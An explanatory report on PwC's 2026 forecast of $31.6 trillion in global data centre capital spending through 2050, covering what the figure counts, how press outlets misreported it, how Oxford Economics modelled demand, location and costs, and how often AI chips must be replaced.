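# PwC's estimate of $31.6 trillion in AI infrastructure spending through 2050

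## What PwC published and what the figure counts

On 2 September 2026 PwC, an international network of accounting and consulting firms, published its first Global Data Centre Outlook. PwC forecasts that the world will spend $31.6 trillion on data centres from 2026 to 2050. A data centre is a building or campus that houses many computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Cloud services, websites and AI systems run in data centres. PwC commissioned the model behind the forecast from Oxford Economics, an economic forecasting firm.

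Newspapers, trade journals and business sites reported the estimate the same day. Semafor covered it for a general audience on 8 September in *Global AI infrastructure spending could top $31T, PwC estimates* (2026), alongside several new data centre deals in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### The headline numbers

The forecast covers capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings and servers. PwC's main forecast, which it calls the central scenario, puts annual data centre capex at roughly $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. The $31.6 trillion is the total for all twenty-five years. Dividing by twenty-five gives an average of about $1.26 trillion a year.

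The Americas account for $16.5 trillion of the total, and the United States alone for $15.1 trillion, or 48%. PwC expects $8.2 trillion in the Asia-Pacific region, $5.6 trillion in Europe, $1.1 trillion in the Middle East and $255 billion in Africa.

PwC's estimates range from about $22 trillion, if people and businesses adopt AI more slowly than its central scenario assumes, to about $50 trillion, if they adopt it faster. PwC also tested two political cases. In one, governments tighten export controls on advanced chips. In the other, they pursue digital sovereignty, which means keeping important data and computing on a country's own territory or under its own control.

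| Scenario | Capex, 2026–2050 | Difference from central scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Central | $31.6 trillion | – |
| Faster AI adoption | about $50 trillion | about +$18 trillion |
| Slower AI adoption | about $22 trillion | about −$10 trillion |
| Tighter chip export controls | $25.5 trillion | about −$6 trillion |
| Digital sovereignty | $29.5 trillion | about −$2 trillion |

PwC attaches no probability to any of these scenarios. It calls the central scenario the most likely path under current assumptions and describes the others as "coherent departures from that trajectory rather than ranked risks". The central scenario could still have less than a 50% chance of occurring, since it is one of several. PwC also does not state how likely the true total is to fall between $22 trillion and $50 trillion, so the range is not a confidence interval. The top of the range is nearly twice as far from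 the central figure as the bottom is.

### What is in the total and what is not

PwC counts spending on both buildings and structures and information and communications technology (ICT) equipment. It defines buildings and structures as the physical infrastructure needed to construct and operate a data centre, including power and cooling systems. ICT equipment is the servers, chips, storage and networking hardware inside.

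Much of the equipment money goes to accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, as AI requires. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind. AI companies use them to make models, which is called training, and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. The largest buyers so far have been the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest cloud computing services. PwC expects AI developers, ordinary businesses and governments to become important customers as well.

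Most of the forecast spending is on computing equipment rather than data centre buildings. Equipment makes up 70% of annual capex in 2026, and PwC expects that share to reach 93% by 2050 because it assumes that owners will replace the hardware every four to six years but keep the buildings. *Singapore's next data centre chapter*, by PwC Singapore partners Wilkinson and Mason, puts that country's spending in 2026 at about $5 billion for equipment and $2 billion for construction. By 2050, it forecasts $16.6 billion a year for equipment and $2.5 billion for construction.

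PwC is less clear about what the figure excludes. Its method note does not mention power stations, public grid upgrades or land. Running costs such as electricity bills, salaries and repairs are by definition not capex. PwC mentions utility connections as part of a site's core infrastructure and observes that operators increasingly bring their own generators, but it does not explain whether a gas turbine beside a data centre is among the "power systems" it counts. The model covers 46 countries and territories, which PwC describes as the vast majority of global economic activity. PwC calls their sum a global total without explaining how it treats spending elsewhere.

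PwC separately forecasts $25 trillion of spending on power infrastructure from 2024 to 2050 in *Global infrastructure spending to top $150 trillion through 2050* (2026), the April announcement of a wider outlook that also uses Oxford Economics data. That sum covers power for every purpose, so adding it to the $31.6 trillion would not give the full cost of AI. It does give an idea of how much spending the September count leaves out.

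PwC's April outlook counted data centre buildings but not the equipment in them. It showed annual spending on those buildings rising from $113.8 billion in 2024 to $251.8 billion in 2027. The September figures fit this well. If equipment takes 70% of the $800 billion in 2026, about $240 billion remains for buildings, by this report's calculation. The other $560 billion is for equipment, which the September outlook added. Adding the two outlooks together would count the buildings twice.

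Other forecasters include different kinds of spending. McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which runs only to 2030, allocates a quarter of AI-related investment to a group of suppliers whose work includes power plants and transmission lines as well as cooling and electrical equipment. Two totals for "data centre investment" can therefore differ by hundreds of billions of dollars even if the forecasters agree about the future.

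### "AI infrastructure" means all data centres

PwC announced the forecast under the heading *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026), and most headlines repeated the phrase. But Oxford Economics modelled capex on all data centres, including those that store company records, serve web pages and run ordinary cloud software on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that did most of this work before the AI boom.

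In the Outlook, PwC lists cloud migration, the move of companies' existing software into rented data centres, as one source of near-term demand. It describes Africa as the only region whose central scenario does not depend on AI succeeding, because most of the spending there is on basic digital infrastructure that would pay off anyway.

PwC does not divide the $31.6 trillion between AI and everything else. McKinsey divides its total of $6.7 trillion by 2030 into $5.2 trillion for AI and $1.5 trillion, a little over a fifth, for traditional computing. McKinsey also expects AI to account for about 70% of demand for data centre capacity by 2030. The property company JLL expects half, according to Peck's trade-press summary of its outlook, *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*.

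AI probably accounts for a large share of PwC's total, and that share should grow as GPUs take more of the equipment budget. But the $31.6 trillion also includes non-AI spending, so readers cannot compare it directly with AI revenue. The $22 trillion total in the slower-adoption scenario does not separate AI from non-AI spending either. That scenario assumes fewer GPU purchases than planned, but its total still includes a great deal of AI spending.

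### Misreadings and press coverage

PwC's $31.6 trillion is the cumulative total of spending through 2050. The phrase "$31.6 trillion by 2050" invites the most serious mistake, which is to read the total as annual spending in 2050. PwC forecasts $1.8 trillion for that year. CoStar News' *Global capital spending on data centers projected to top $31 trillion* (2026) makes the distinction clear by calling the figure "cumulative". The Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Data Center Spending to Reach $31.6 Trillion by 2050 on AI Boom* compares the total with the gross domestic product of the United States, roughly $30 trillion. That sets twenty-five years of global spending against one year of one country's output. PwC's average annual figure is about 4% of current US output (this report's calculation) and a smaller share of the world's.

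Some outlets misreported PwC's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* says the money will be spent "in the next decade and a half". That would require an average of $2.1 trillion a year, more than PwC expects even in 2050. It also presents $31.6 trillion as the most that spending "could reach", although it is the middle case. The headline of Portfolio Adviser's *PwC* (2026) gives the sum in pounds, but the article gives it in dollars. At the exchange rate that Peck used for JLL's figures, £31.6 trillion would be about $43 trillion.

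PwC states all its figures in real dollars, meaning that it has removed inflation, and converts other currencies at 2025 exchange rates. The rise from $800 billion to $1.8 trillion is therefore growth in what the money buys. Prices will presumably rise too, so the sums that companies report in 2050 would be larger. With inflation of 2% a year, for instance, $1.8 trillion in 2025 dollars would be reported as nearly $3 trillion in 2050. Company announcements are in the dollars of the day, so comparing them with PwC's later years without adjusting for inflation makes the forecast look smaller than it is. PwC also doesn't mention discounting, investors' practice of giving less weight to money spent or received far in the future, so a dollar spent in 2050 seems to count as much toward the total as a dollar spent in 2026.

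Coverage differed most in how much of the forecast's uncertainty it reported. The Outlook gives a range of $22 trillion to $50 trillion, but PwC's press release gives only the central figure and the two political scenarios, as does Portfolio Adviser. Bloomberg included the $50 trillion high end but not the $22 trillion low end, though it did report that disrupted chip supplies could cut investment by nearly 20% and that much of the forecast depends on electricity. Fox Business' *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050* and Data Center Frontier's *PwC Maps $31.6 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout Through 2050* give the full range, which Data Center Frontier's editor Matt Vincent calls "enormous". Fierce Network's *AI boom through 2050 hinges on power supply, politics, PwC says* gives only the central figure in the summary points at the top, but includes the range in the first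 sentence of the article.

The most sceptical coverage was The Next Web's *PwC projects that the global investment in AI infrastructure will reach*, which argued that a 24-year model needs assumptions about demand, chip prices and how long the current boom will last, and that nobody can make these with much confidence. It suggested that the 93% equipment share might hold up better than the total. That is a reasonable guess, since the share depends mainly on how fast hardware ages relative to buildings, while the total depends on how much of both the world will want.

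### PwC's interest in the subject

The Next Web also pointed out that PwC has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies and investors on the kinds of project that its research covers. PwC can sell more of this advice if more data centres are planned. Its *AI Infrastructure services* page, which is aimed at investors, developers, operators and governments, puts the $31.6 trillion figure above offers to help clients "validate demand", build business cases, raise capital and choose suppliers. In *Data Centers*, PwC's Indian firm describes itself as a partner for the whole life of a facility, from design and finance to decommissioning.

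This interest can also favour caution, because clients pay for warnings too. The Outlook contains several, including that investors often underprice the risk of chips becoming obsolete. *The Gigawatt Bubble*, from PwC's strategy consulting arm, Strategy&, goes further. It accepts that data centres' demand for energy could double or triple by 2030, but argues that such growth is not "a foregone conclusion" and that several factors could sharply lower it. PwC is much more confident in the Outlook's closing pages, where it answers "It does" to whether the capital exists and "It is" to whether the demand is real.

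None of this is evidence that Oxford Economics miscalculated. PwC's commercial interest more plausibly affected the presentation, which the firm controlled. It applied the AI label to a figure that covers all data centres, and it sent journalists a single large number without its range.

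## How the $31.6 trillion was calculated

PwC explains the calculation in a short method note at the end of the Outlook. Oxford Economics forecast how much data centre capacity the world will need, divided that capacity among countries, and then multiplied it by the cost of buildings and equipment. The note describes these steps and the main assumptions but gives few of the numbers behind them. Readers can recover some of those numbers from PwC's other publications and the sources it used.

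### Demand: from economic growth to megawatts

Oxford Economics started from the long-run relationship between economic activity and the use of digital services. It modelled each country's demand for web and data services with a logistic curve, then scaled the result by the country's expected economic growth. A logistic curve is S-shaped: people take up a new technology slowly at first, then faster, and growth levels off once most of those who want it have it. The standard formula is

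A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A(t) is the share of people or businesses using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of the rise, and m is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling.

With invented values of 80% for the ceiling, 2030 for the midpoint and 0.3 for r, use would be 19% in 2026, 40% in 2030, 76% in 2040 and 80% in 2050. It would gain 21 percentage points in the first four years but only four from 2040 to 2050. With a curve like this, new users add almost nothing to demand late in the forecast, so any growth in those years has to come from a larger economy, heavier use by existing users or more expensive equipment.

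PwC doesn't publish the ceilings or speeds of its curves. The ceiling is harder to estimate, because a curve that levels off at 40% can look almost identical in its early years to one that levels off at 80%. Businesses have bought web and cloud services for decades, but there are only a few years of data on generative AI. PwC also doesn't explain how it accounts for AI use in a curve that it describes as covering "web and data services" in general.

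Oxford Economics projects that spending on internet and cloud services in Asia will nearly double to about $300 billion by 2035, according to Wee's *Powering growth*. PwC does not say whether it used that projection in the Outlook.

The next step converts demand into megawatts of IT load, the electric power that the computing equipment in a data centre can draw. For this, Oxford Economics used data from the International Energy Agency and the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, among other sources. It also needed a utilisation rate, the average share of capacity in use, because operators keep some capacity spare. If demand averages 60 MW, an operator needs 100 MW of capacity at 60% utilisation but only 80 MW at 75%. PwC says that Oxford Economics based its long-run rate on historical data but does not give the rate, and a difference of a few percentage points would change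 the capacity forecast for every country.

Fan, Wilson and colleagues note in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that few studies project data centres' energy demand more than five years ahead, because the uncertainty is so high. PwC defended its longer horizon in its April outlook, *Global Infrastructure Outlook 2025–50* (2026), arguing that lists of announced projects cannot support long-term projections because nobody has yet announced the projects of the 2040s. That is a good reason to prefer an economic model to a list of projects, but the model may still be inaccurate for the 2040s because it depends on a relationship between growth and computing that Oxford Economics estimated mostly from the years before the AI boom.

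### Location: dividing the capacity among countries

Oxford Economics divided the global capacity among 46 countries and territories using a multivariate regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. The regression has 11 variables, of which PwC names six: electricity prices, power lost in transmission and distribution, the presence of hyperscale cloud companies, semiconductor trade, ICT service exports and the maturity of a country's cybersecurity.

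For the years to 2030, Oxford Economics combined the results with the pipeline of planned data centre projects. After 2030, the forecast shifts to a long-run distribution. A country's near-term figures therefore depend heavily on what developers have said they will build, and some of those projects may never open.

Eleven variables are a lot for 46 countries. If Oxford Economics used one observation per country, it had about four countries for each variable, and estimates from so little data can change substantially when one or two countries are removed. Several years of data per country would help, but PwC does not say whether the regression used them. Hyperscale cloud presence is also very close to what the regression is meant to predict, because cloud companies are present where they have data centres. Including it will tend to make the regression predict future capacity where capacity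 already exists.

PwC predicts that the map of global computing in 2050 "will look very little like the map of 2026", but the few country figures it has published suggest a smaller change. Wilkinson and Mason put combined annual spending for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam at roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $69.7 billion in 2050. Their share of the world total falls from 4.5% to 3.9% (author's calculation), while Singapore's share rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. Larger shifts may be happening elsewhere.

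### Cost: from megawatts to dollars

Oxford Economics then turned capacity into capital expenditure. PwC does not print a formula, but its description amounts to this:

Annual capex = (new MW × building cost per MW) + ((new MW + replaced MW) × equipment cost per MW)

Owners pay for a building once, but they pay for equipment when the building opens and again each time they replace it, which PwC assumes happens every four to six years.

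The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to give equipment shares close to PwC's. Each megawatt of capacity costs $10 million for buildings and $15 million for equipment throughout. Owners replace a fifth of their existing equipment each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 300 MW | 2,000 MW |
| New capacity | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Capacity with replaced equipment | 60 MW | 400 MW |
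| Spending on buildings | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Spending on equipment | $2.4 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Total | $3.4 billion | $7.25 billion |
| Equipment as share of total | 71% | 93% |

Construction halves between the two years, but total spending more than doubles. Prices do not change, and the increase comes entirely from the larger stock of equipment that owners have to replace.

PwC's forecast follows the same pattern, with global spending on data centre buildings falling from about $240 billion in 2026 to about $126 billion in 2050 (author's calculation), even though total spending more than doubles. In the April outlook, construction also slows in the 2030s and then holds steady in the 2040s.

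Oxford Economics based the building costs on an index from Turner & Townsend, a construction management consultancy. The firm's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts the cost at $15.2 per watt in Tokyo, $13.3 in Silicon Valley, $10.8 in Paris and $9.9 in Atlanta. One dollar per watt is $1 million per megawatt, so a 100 MW data centre would cost about $1.5 billion in Tokyo and $1 billion in Atlanta. The lowest figure in the index is $6.12, for Shanghai, according to *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025). Because costs differ this much, the global total also depends on how capacity is divided among countries.

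The index covers less than PwC's description of buildings and structures might suggest. According to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*, the consultancy collected costs from more than 300 projects in over 20 countries and adjusted them to represent an air-cooled data centre of 30 to 50 MW. The costs exclude land, utility works, site works and professional fees. Unless Oxford Economics added these items from another source, the $31.6 trillion excludes them too. If the index covers only a little over 20 countries, Oxford Economics must also have estimated costs for many of its 46 countries and territories.

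Many AI data centres use liquid cooling because their chips produce more heat than air can easily carry away. Turner & Townsend found that liquid-cooled sites in the United States cost 7% to 10% more to build than air-cooled ones of similar capacity, but warned that extensive global data on the cost of AI data centres did not yet exist. A 10% increase in the cost of every new building would raise total spending by only 3% in 2026 and by less than 1% in 2050, because buildings are a small part of the total.

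Equipment costs matter far more, and here PwC's only description of its source is "ICT equipment cost research". It gives no price.

The published figures give an upper limit on the cost of equipment for each new megawatt. In 2026, equipment spending is about 2.3 times building spending. Some of that equipment spending goes to replacements, so the equipment for a new megawatt can cost at most about 2.3 times as much as the building. With building costs of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, the limit is about $23 million to $28 million (author's calculation). This limit is rough because developers pay for many buildings a year or more before they fill them with equipment.

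Other forecasters publish enough data to compare costs per megawatt. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) forecasts roughly 100 gigawatts (GW), or 100,000 MW, of new capacity between 2026 and 2030. JLL values the buildings at $1.2 trillion and expects tenants to spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on IT equipment, which is $12 million per megawatt for buildings and $10 million to $20 million for equipment. McKinsey's fastest-growth scenario has a higher cost of $7.9 trillion for 205 GW of AI capacity, or about $39 million per megawatt. But McKinsey counts only AI capacity, which is more expensive than ordinary cloud capacity, and includes spending on power supply.

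PwC's estimate of spending on buildings in 2026 also seems reasonable. At $11 million per megawatt, $240 billion would pay for about 22 GW. JLL's forecast averages 20 GW a year. The property consultancy Knight Frank expects 33 GW over two years, or 16.5 GW a year, in its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report*. The 22 GW is higher than both forecasts, but some of the money spent in 2026 will pay for data centres that open later, when developers expect to be building more.

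### Why capacity is measured in power and not in computation

Oxford Economics measures data centre capacity in megawatts, not in computation. If new chips do twice as much computation with the same electricity, a 100 MW data centre that installs them still counts as 100 MW, and its owner still pays for 100 MW of equipment. A forecaster who measured demand in computation would instead halve the megawatts needed for the same work and cut the spending forecast. PwC says better performance appears in "what each megawatt can do" and does not lower the cost per megawatt.

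Power is a sensible unit for such a long forecast because a megawatt will be the same in 2050 as it is now, while nobody knows how much computation a chip will perform by then. Power companies and data centre operators also measure capacity in megawatts, so historical data exist. The disadvantage is that this choice of unit relies on an unstated assumption about demand.

PwC recognises that more efficient chips reduce the number of servers needed for a given task but also lower the cost of computing, which makes new tasks worthwhile. Economists call this second effect a rebound. According to PwC's method note, economic growth and the spread of digital services capture both effects "implicitly", which means that Oxford Economics did not estimate them separately.

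A simple formula shows how much depends on the balance between them. Let E be the amount of computation per megawatt compared with today, and suppose that the price of computation falls in proportion as E rises. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Then

MW needed = MW needed today × E^(ε − 1)

If ε is 1, demand for computation grows exactly as fast as efficiency, so the megawatts needed stay the same. If chips become 16 times as efficient, the world needs a quarter of today's megawatts when ε is 0.5 and four times as many when ε is 1.5. These values are invented, and the formula leaves out economic growth and new users, which PwC includes. But PwC's forecast requires demand to keep responding to efficiency about as strongly as it did in the past.

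Computers have become cheaper for decades, and the world has kept buying more of them, which supports PwC's view. AI could well continue the pattern, since developers can use extra computation to train larger models or run a model longer on a problem. But the first stage uses a logistic curve, in which adoption eventually levels off. After that, demand for megawatts will grow more slowly than PwC expects unless each existing user keeps finding uses for ever more computation. If the world needed a quarter less capacity in 2050, spending in that year would be about a quarter lower too, or roughly $1.35 trillion.

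PwC also assumes "no structural break in chip pricing", which rules out a sudden change in either direction, such as a price war among chipmakers or a long shortage. The equipment cost per megawatt still rises, because PwC expects GPUs to take a growing share of equipment spending and they cost more than the general-purpose chips they displace.

If equipment cost 30% less per megawatt from the first year, annual spending would be 21% lower in 2026 and 28% lower in 2050. Reductions of that size over the whole period would lower the $31.6 trillion total by between $6.6 trillion and $8.8 trillion (author's calculation). A 30% increase in equipment costs would add the same amount if customers kept buying as much, but they might buy less at higher prices. PwC's scenarios exclude quantum computing and other fundamentally new kinds of computer.

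### Results by region

The table gives PwC's central forecast by region and what PwC has published about the faster and slower adoption scenarios. The percentage shares and the dollar amounts marked "about" are this report's calculations from PwC's figures.

| Region | Central scenario | Share of total | Faster adoption | Slower adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | $16.5 trillion | 52% | $27.1 trillion | not published |
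| – United States | $15.1 trillion | 48% | not published | not published |
| Asia-Pacific | $8.2 trillion | 26% | about $13.9 trillion | about $5.4 trillion |
| Europe | $5.6 trillion | 18% | about $6.9 trillion | not published |
| Middle East | $1.1 trillion | 3% | not published | not published |
| Africa | $255 billion | 1% | not published | not published |

The other countries of the Americas together receive $1.4 trillion, less than a tenth of the US figure. PwC attributes the US lead to the country's chip industry, AI developers and hyperscalers. The US share of spending is well above its share of the world economy, while Europe and Asia-Pacific are below theirs. PwC blames Europe's lower share on limited power, slow planning and regulation that varies by country. In Asia-Pacific, China and India add the most demand.

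The forecast for each region may cover only some of its countries. PwC's April outlook used a group of countries to represent each region: four for Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), six Gulf states for the Middle East and five countries for the Americas. In total, the outlook covered 45 countries and territories, which PwC says produced 88% of world output. The September forecast covers 46, but PwC does not list them. If the groups are nearly the same, the $255 billion for Africa is a forecast for about four countries.

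### The faster and slower adoption scenarios

In the faster scenario, AI use in every country grows at the rate the United Arab Emirates has achieved. PwC took the data from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimated that 64.0% of working-age people in the Emirates were using AI at the end of 2025, the highest share in the world. The share was 59.4% earlier in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. It had reached 70.1% by the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

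PwC does not define the growth rate it used, and the definition makes a big difference. The rise from 59.4% to 64.0% is 4.6 percentage points, or 7.7% of the earlier figure. The Star reports average use of 15.4% in the developing countries. If the 59.4% and 64.0% estimates are half a year apart, adding 4.6 points every half year would bring these countries to 64% in about five years, while growing by 7.7% every half year would take nearly ten (author's calculation).

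Either way, the scenario would be hard for poorer countries to meet. Middle East AI News attributes the Emirates' lead to early government programmes, training and unusually high public trust in AI, at about 67%, compared with 32% in the United States. The Star reports that Microsoft's researchers attribute the gap between rich and poor countries to differences in internet access, digital skills and electricity. That gap widened by 1.5 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Governments cannot quickly copy the Emirates if many of their citizens lack reliable internet access.

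Microsoft also counts users, not the amount of computing they use, which is what PwC needs to forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and someone who runs AI programs all day each count as one user, although the second may use thousands of times as much capacity. A country could therefore match the Emirates' share of users and need far fewer data centres per person. PwC could also underestimate demand if existing users start giving AI much longer tasks. The scenario does not account for how fast AI improves.

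The regional results show that both supply and demand limit spending in the model. Faster adoption raises spending by 69% in Asia-Pacific and 64% in the Americas but by only 23% in Europe. PwC says Europe is already short of supply in the central scenario, so it cannot build much more when demand rises. If the global total with faster adoption is $50 trillion, the published figures leave about $2 trillion for the Middle East and Africa, compared with less than $1.4 trillion in the central scenario.

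In PwC's slower scenario, AI use turns out shallower than the planned data centres require. Operators cut GPU orders first and reduce construction later, once the excess capacity becomes obvious. PwC describes the result as "stadium-sized data centres around the world sitting half empty". It gives no adoption rate for this scenario, so it is unclear how far AI use would have to fall short to produce it.

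It makes sense that chips would be cut before buildings, since an operator can cancel next year's chips more easily than a half-finished building. This also explains why the United States could lose the most in dollars, because GPUs make up much of what its planned projects would buy. Spending in Asia-Pacific varies the most in percentage terms, falling 34% under slower adoption.

Even the slower scenario is fairly optimistic. It totals about $22 trillion over twenty-five years, an average of $880 billion a year, which is 10% more than the $800 billion spent in 2026. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the total would be $20 trillion. PwC says that spending continues to rise across its plausible range. It models a temporary drop when export controls restrict the supply of chips, but no scenario in which spending peaks around 2026 and then stays lower.

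### Do the annual figures add up to the total?

PwC has published annual spending for only three years of the central scenario: roughly $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. Joining these points with straight lines and adding up all twenty-five years gives about $34.1 trillion, while assuming constant percentage growth between them gives about $33.5 trillion (author's calculations). Both totals are higher than PwC's $31.6 trillion.

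The difference is too large to come from rounding. The lowest figures that would round to the published ones are $750 billion, $1.05 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Even with those figures, total spending would be $32.9 trillion if annual spending rose in a straight line between them, and $32.2 trillion if it grew at a constant rate between them. Annual spending must therefore be lower than both paths for part of the period.

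Most of the shortfall probably comes after 2030. Straight lines give $4.75 trillion for the five years to 2030. PwC's *Where to play in the increasingly diverse data centre economy* (July 2026) projected about $5.1 trillion by the end of 2030, but did not state the starting year or whether the figure came from the same model. If the model was the same and the count began in 2026, spending through 2030 would be above the straight line, leaving $26.5 trillion for the following twenty years. That is an average of $1.33 trillion a year, compared with $1.47 trillion on the straight line.

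If the first five years total $4.75 trillion, annual spending could stay at $1.1 trillion until about 2037, then climb steadily to $1.8 trillion in 2050, for a total of $31.6 trillion. Many other paths would fit that total, including one in which spending falls in the early 2030s.

One possible reason is a slowdown in construction after 2027, which the figures in PwC's April outlook suggest. PwC expected annual spending on data centre buildings to reach $252 billion in 2027, but put the total for 2024 to 2032 at just over $1.5 trillion. Unless spending was very uneven before 2027, that leaves an average of only about $160 billion a year for 2028 to 2032 (author's calculation). A slowdown would also reduce purchases of equipment for new buildings, and replacements in existing buildings would take some years to make up the difference.

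In PwC's figures, annual spending grows more slowly after 2030. It rises by an average of $75 billion a year until then and $35 billion a year afterwards, and percentage growth falls from about 8% a year to 2.5%. The Outlook says annual spending "accelerates over time", but the figures do not show that for the period as a whole. Growth may speed up again after a pause in the 2030s, but PwC has not published the figures for the years that would show it.

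Spending at the 2026 rate through 2050 would total $20 trillion, or 63% of PwC's estimate. The growth in annual spending that PwC expects after 2026 adds the other $11.6 trillion.

### Spending as a share of the world economy

The $31.6 trillion total looks less dramatic when annual spending is compared with world GDP. PwC publishes no GDP forecast alongside its spending figures, so this comparison assumes, for illustration, that world output is about $120 trillion in 2026. Data centre spending of $800 billion that year would be about 0.7% of output. In 2050, spending of $1.8 trillion would be about 0.74% of output if the world economy grows by 3% a year after inflation, 0.83% if it grows by 2.5%, and 0.93% if it grows by 2%.

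If the world economy grows by 2.5% to 3% a year, data centre spending stays between about 0.7% and 0.8% of world GDP for most of the period. The share rises until 2030 and then changes little, because PwC projects that spending will grow about 2.5% a year after that. This fits Oxford Economics' model, in which economic growth is one of the main drivers of demand. PwC is forecasting that, until 2050, the world will spend about the same share of its income on data centres as it does at the height of the current boom.

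### What outsiders cannot check

The largest gap in PwC's publication is that it gives no figure for global capacity in megawatts for any year, even though its whole calculation depends on that number. JLL and McKinsey both publish gigawatts alongside their dollar totals, so readers can divide dollars by gigawatts and judge whether the cost is plausible. Readers of PwC's forecast cannot tell whether it assumes many cheap megawatts or fewer, more expensive ones, which would need very different amounts of electricity.

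PwC also omits the equipment cost per megawatt, the source of that figure and the rate at which it rises as GPUs replace other chips. It withholds the ceilings of the adoption curves, the utilisation rate, five of the regression's 11 variables and all of its estimated weights. Oxford Economics sells its forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to keep some of this private. Yearly totals for capacity and spending would reveal little of the method, but they would show whether PwC expects a slump in the 2030s, which someone investing in a data centre today would want to know.

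## How long AI chips last and what replacing them costs

PwC's forecast of rising spending depends on owners replacing their equipment every four to six years. PwC projects that these replacements will raise equipment's share of capital spending from 70% in 2026 to 93% in 2050.

The 70% is close to the share Microsoft reports. Its capex was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, of which two-thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Nobody can check the 93% this way yet, because large AI data centres are too new for their owners to have replaced the equipment several times.

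### The cost of one campus over 20 years

At a single site, the cost of replacing equipment quickly overtakes the cost of the building. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200 MW campus for training AI at $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion, and equipment costs $5.6 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, equivalent to a similar $7.6 billion for 200 MW.

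The table extends Van Nieuwerburgh's figures over 20 years, assuming that each new set of equipment costs as much as the first (author's calculation).

| Equipment renewed every | Sets bought in 20 years | Equipment cost | Total with building and power | Equipment per $1 of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | $28.0 billion | $30.6 billion | $12.70 |
| 5 years | 4 | $22.4 billion | $25.0 billion | $10.20 |
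| 6 years | 3 | $16.8 billion | $19.4 billion | $7.60 |

In the six-year case, the owner buys the third set in year 12 and keeps it until the campus closes. Buying a fourth set in year 18 would raise the cost to that of the five-year case, for only two years of use.

Equipment is 68% of the initial cost but 87% to 92% of the cost over 20 years, so PwC's figure of 93% for 2050 is plausible if owners keep replacing their equipment. Replacing it every four years instead of every six adds $11.2 billion, about five times the price of the building.

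These totals may be too low, because the $5.6 billion covers only the 70% of capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh assigns to GPUs, at $40 million per megawatt. Filling the whole campus at that price would cost $8 billion each time.

The table also assumes that the building stays useful for 20 years. PwC acknowledges that denser racks of AI chips can force owners to upgrade the power and cooling systems. Lee and Greenbaum (2026) report in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis, that some data centres designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips. An owner might then have to rebuild part of the site as well as replace the chips. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta has signed up for five successive four-year leases at its planned Hyperion campus, from 2029 to 2049, and can give up part of the campus at each renewal.

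### PwC's $12 of equipment for each $1 of construction

PwC claims that every $1 of construction "effectively commits the market to roughly $12" of future equipment spending, but it doesn't show the calculation. The 70:30 split between equipment and buildings in 2026 means $2.33 of equipment for each $1 of building. If filling a building with equipment once costs that much, reaching $12 would take slightly more than five fillings. PwC expects three to five over 20 years, which would give $7 to $11.70.

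The claim is easier to defend if equipment becomes more expensive, which PwC expects as GPUs displace cheaper chips. If equipment costs rise by 3% a year after inflation, four sets bought five years apart would cost $11.80 for each $1 of building (author's calculation). But the ratio also depends on the price of the building. Lee and Greenbaum assume that each GPU, including its share of the server, costs $80,500 and uses 3,000 watts, and that the data centre costs $15 million per megawatt. At those prices, a megawatt of GPUs costs about $27 million, or $1.80 for each $1 of building, and the data centre would have to be filled with GPUs nearly seven times to reach $12.

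The ratio of $12 of equipment to $1 of building does not hold across the full $31.6 trillion. It would leave only $2.4 trillion for buildings, an average of $97 billion a year, which is less than PwC's figures imply for either 2026 ($240 billion) or 2050 ($126 billion). If construction spending falls steadily between those two years, the forecast contains about $6 of equipment for each $1 of building. In its April outlook, PwC expected the construction boom to give way after 2032 to a period of making better use of existing buildings, which suggests a faster fall. If construction spending falls to $126 billion a year by 2033 and stays there, the ratio is about $8 to $1 (author's calculations).

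Part of the gap exists because the forecast stops in 2050. Owners who build in the 2040s will buy most of their replacement equipment after the forecast ends. In 2050 alone, equipment spending is about 13 times building spending, but most of that equipment goes into buildings from earlier decades.

"Commits" is also too strong a word, because owners do not have to re-equip a data centre, and PwC's own slower-adoption scenario leaves data centres half empty. An investor who treats the $12 as certain assumes that customers will still want the capacity each time the equipment needs replacing.

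### How much the useful life matters

Lee and Greenbaum found that, of the assumptions they examined, the useful life of the chips has the most influence on the cost of the AI build-out. Their baseline of $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031 starts from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales. They tested chip lives from three to seven years. Chips need replacing much sooner than buildings, which typically last about 20 years, or power equipment, which lasts 25 or more, so a change of a year or two in chip life alters total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

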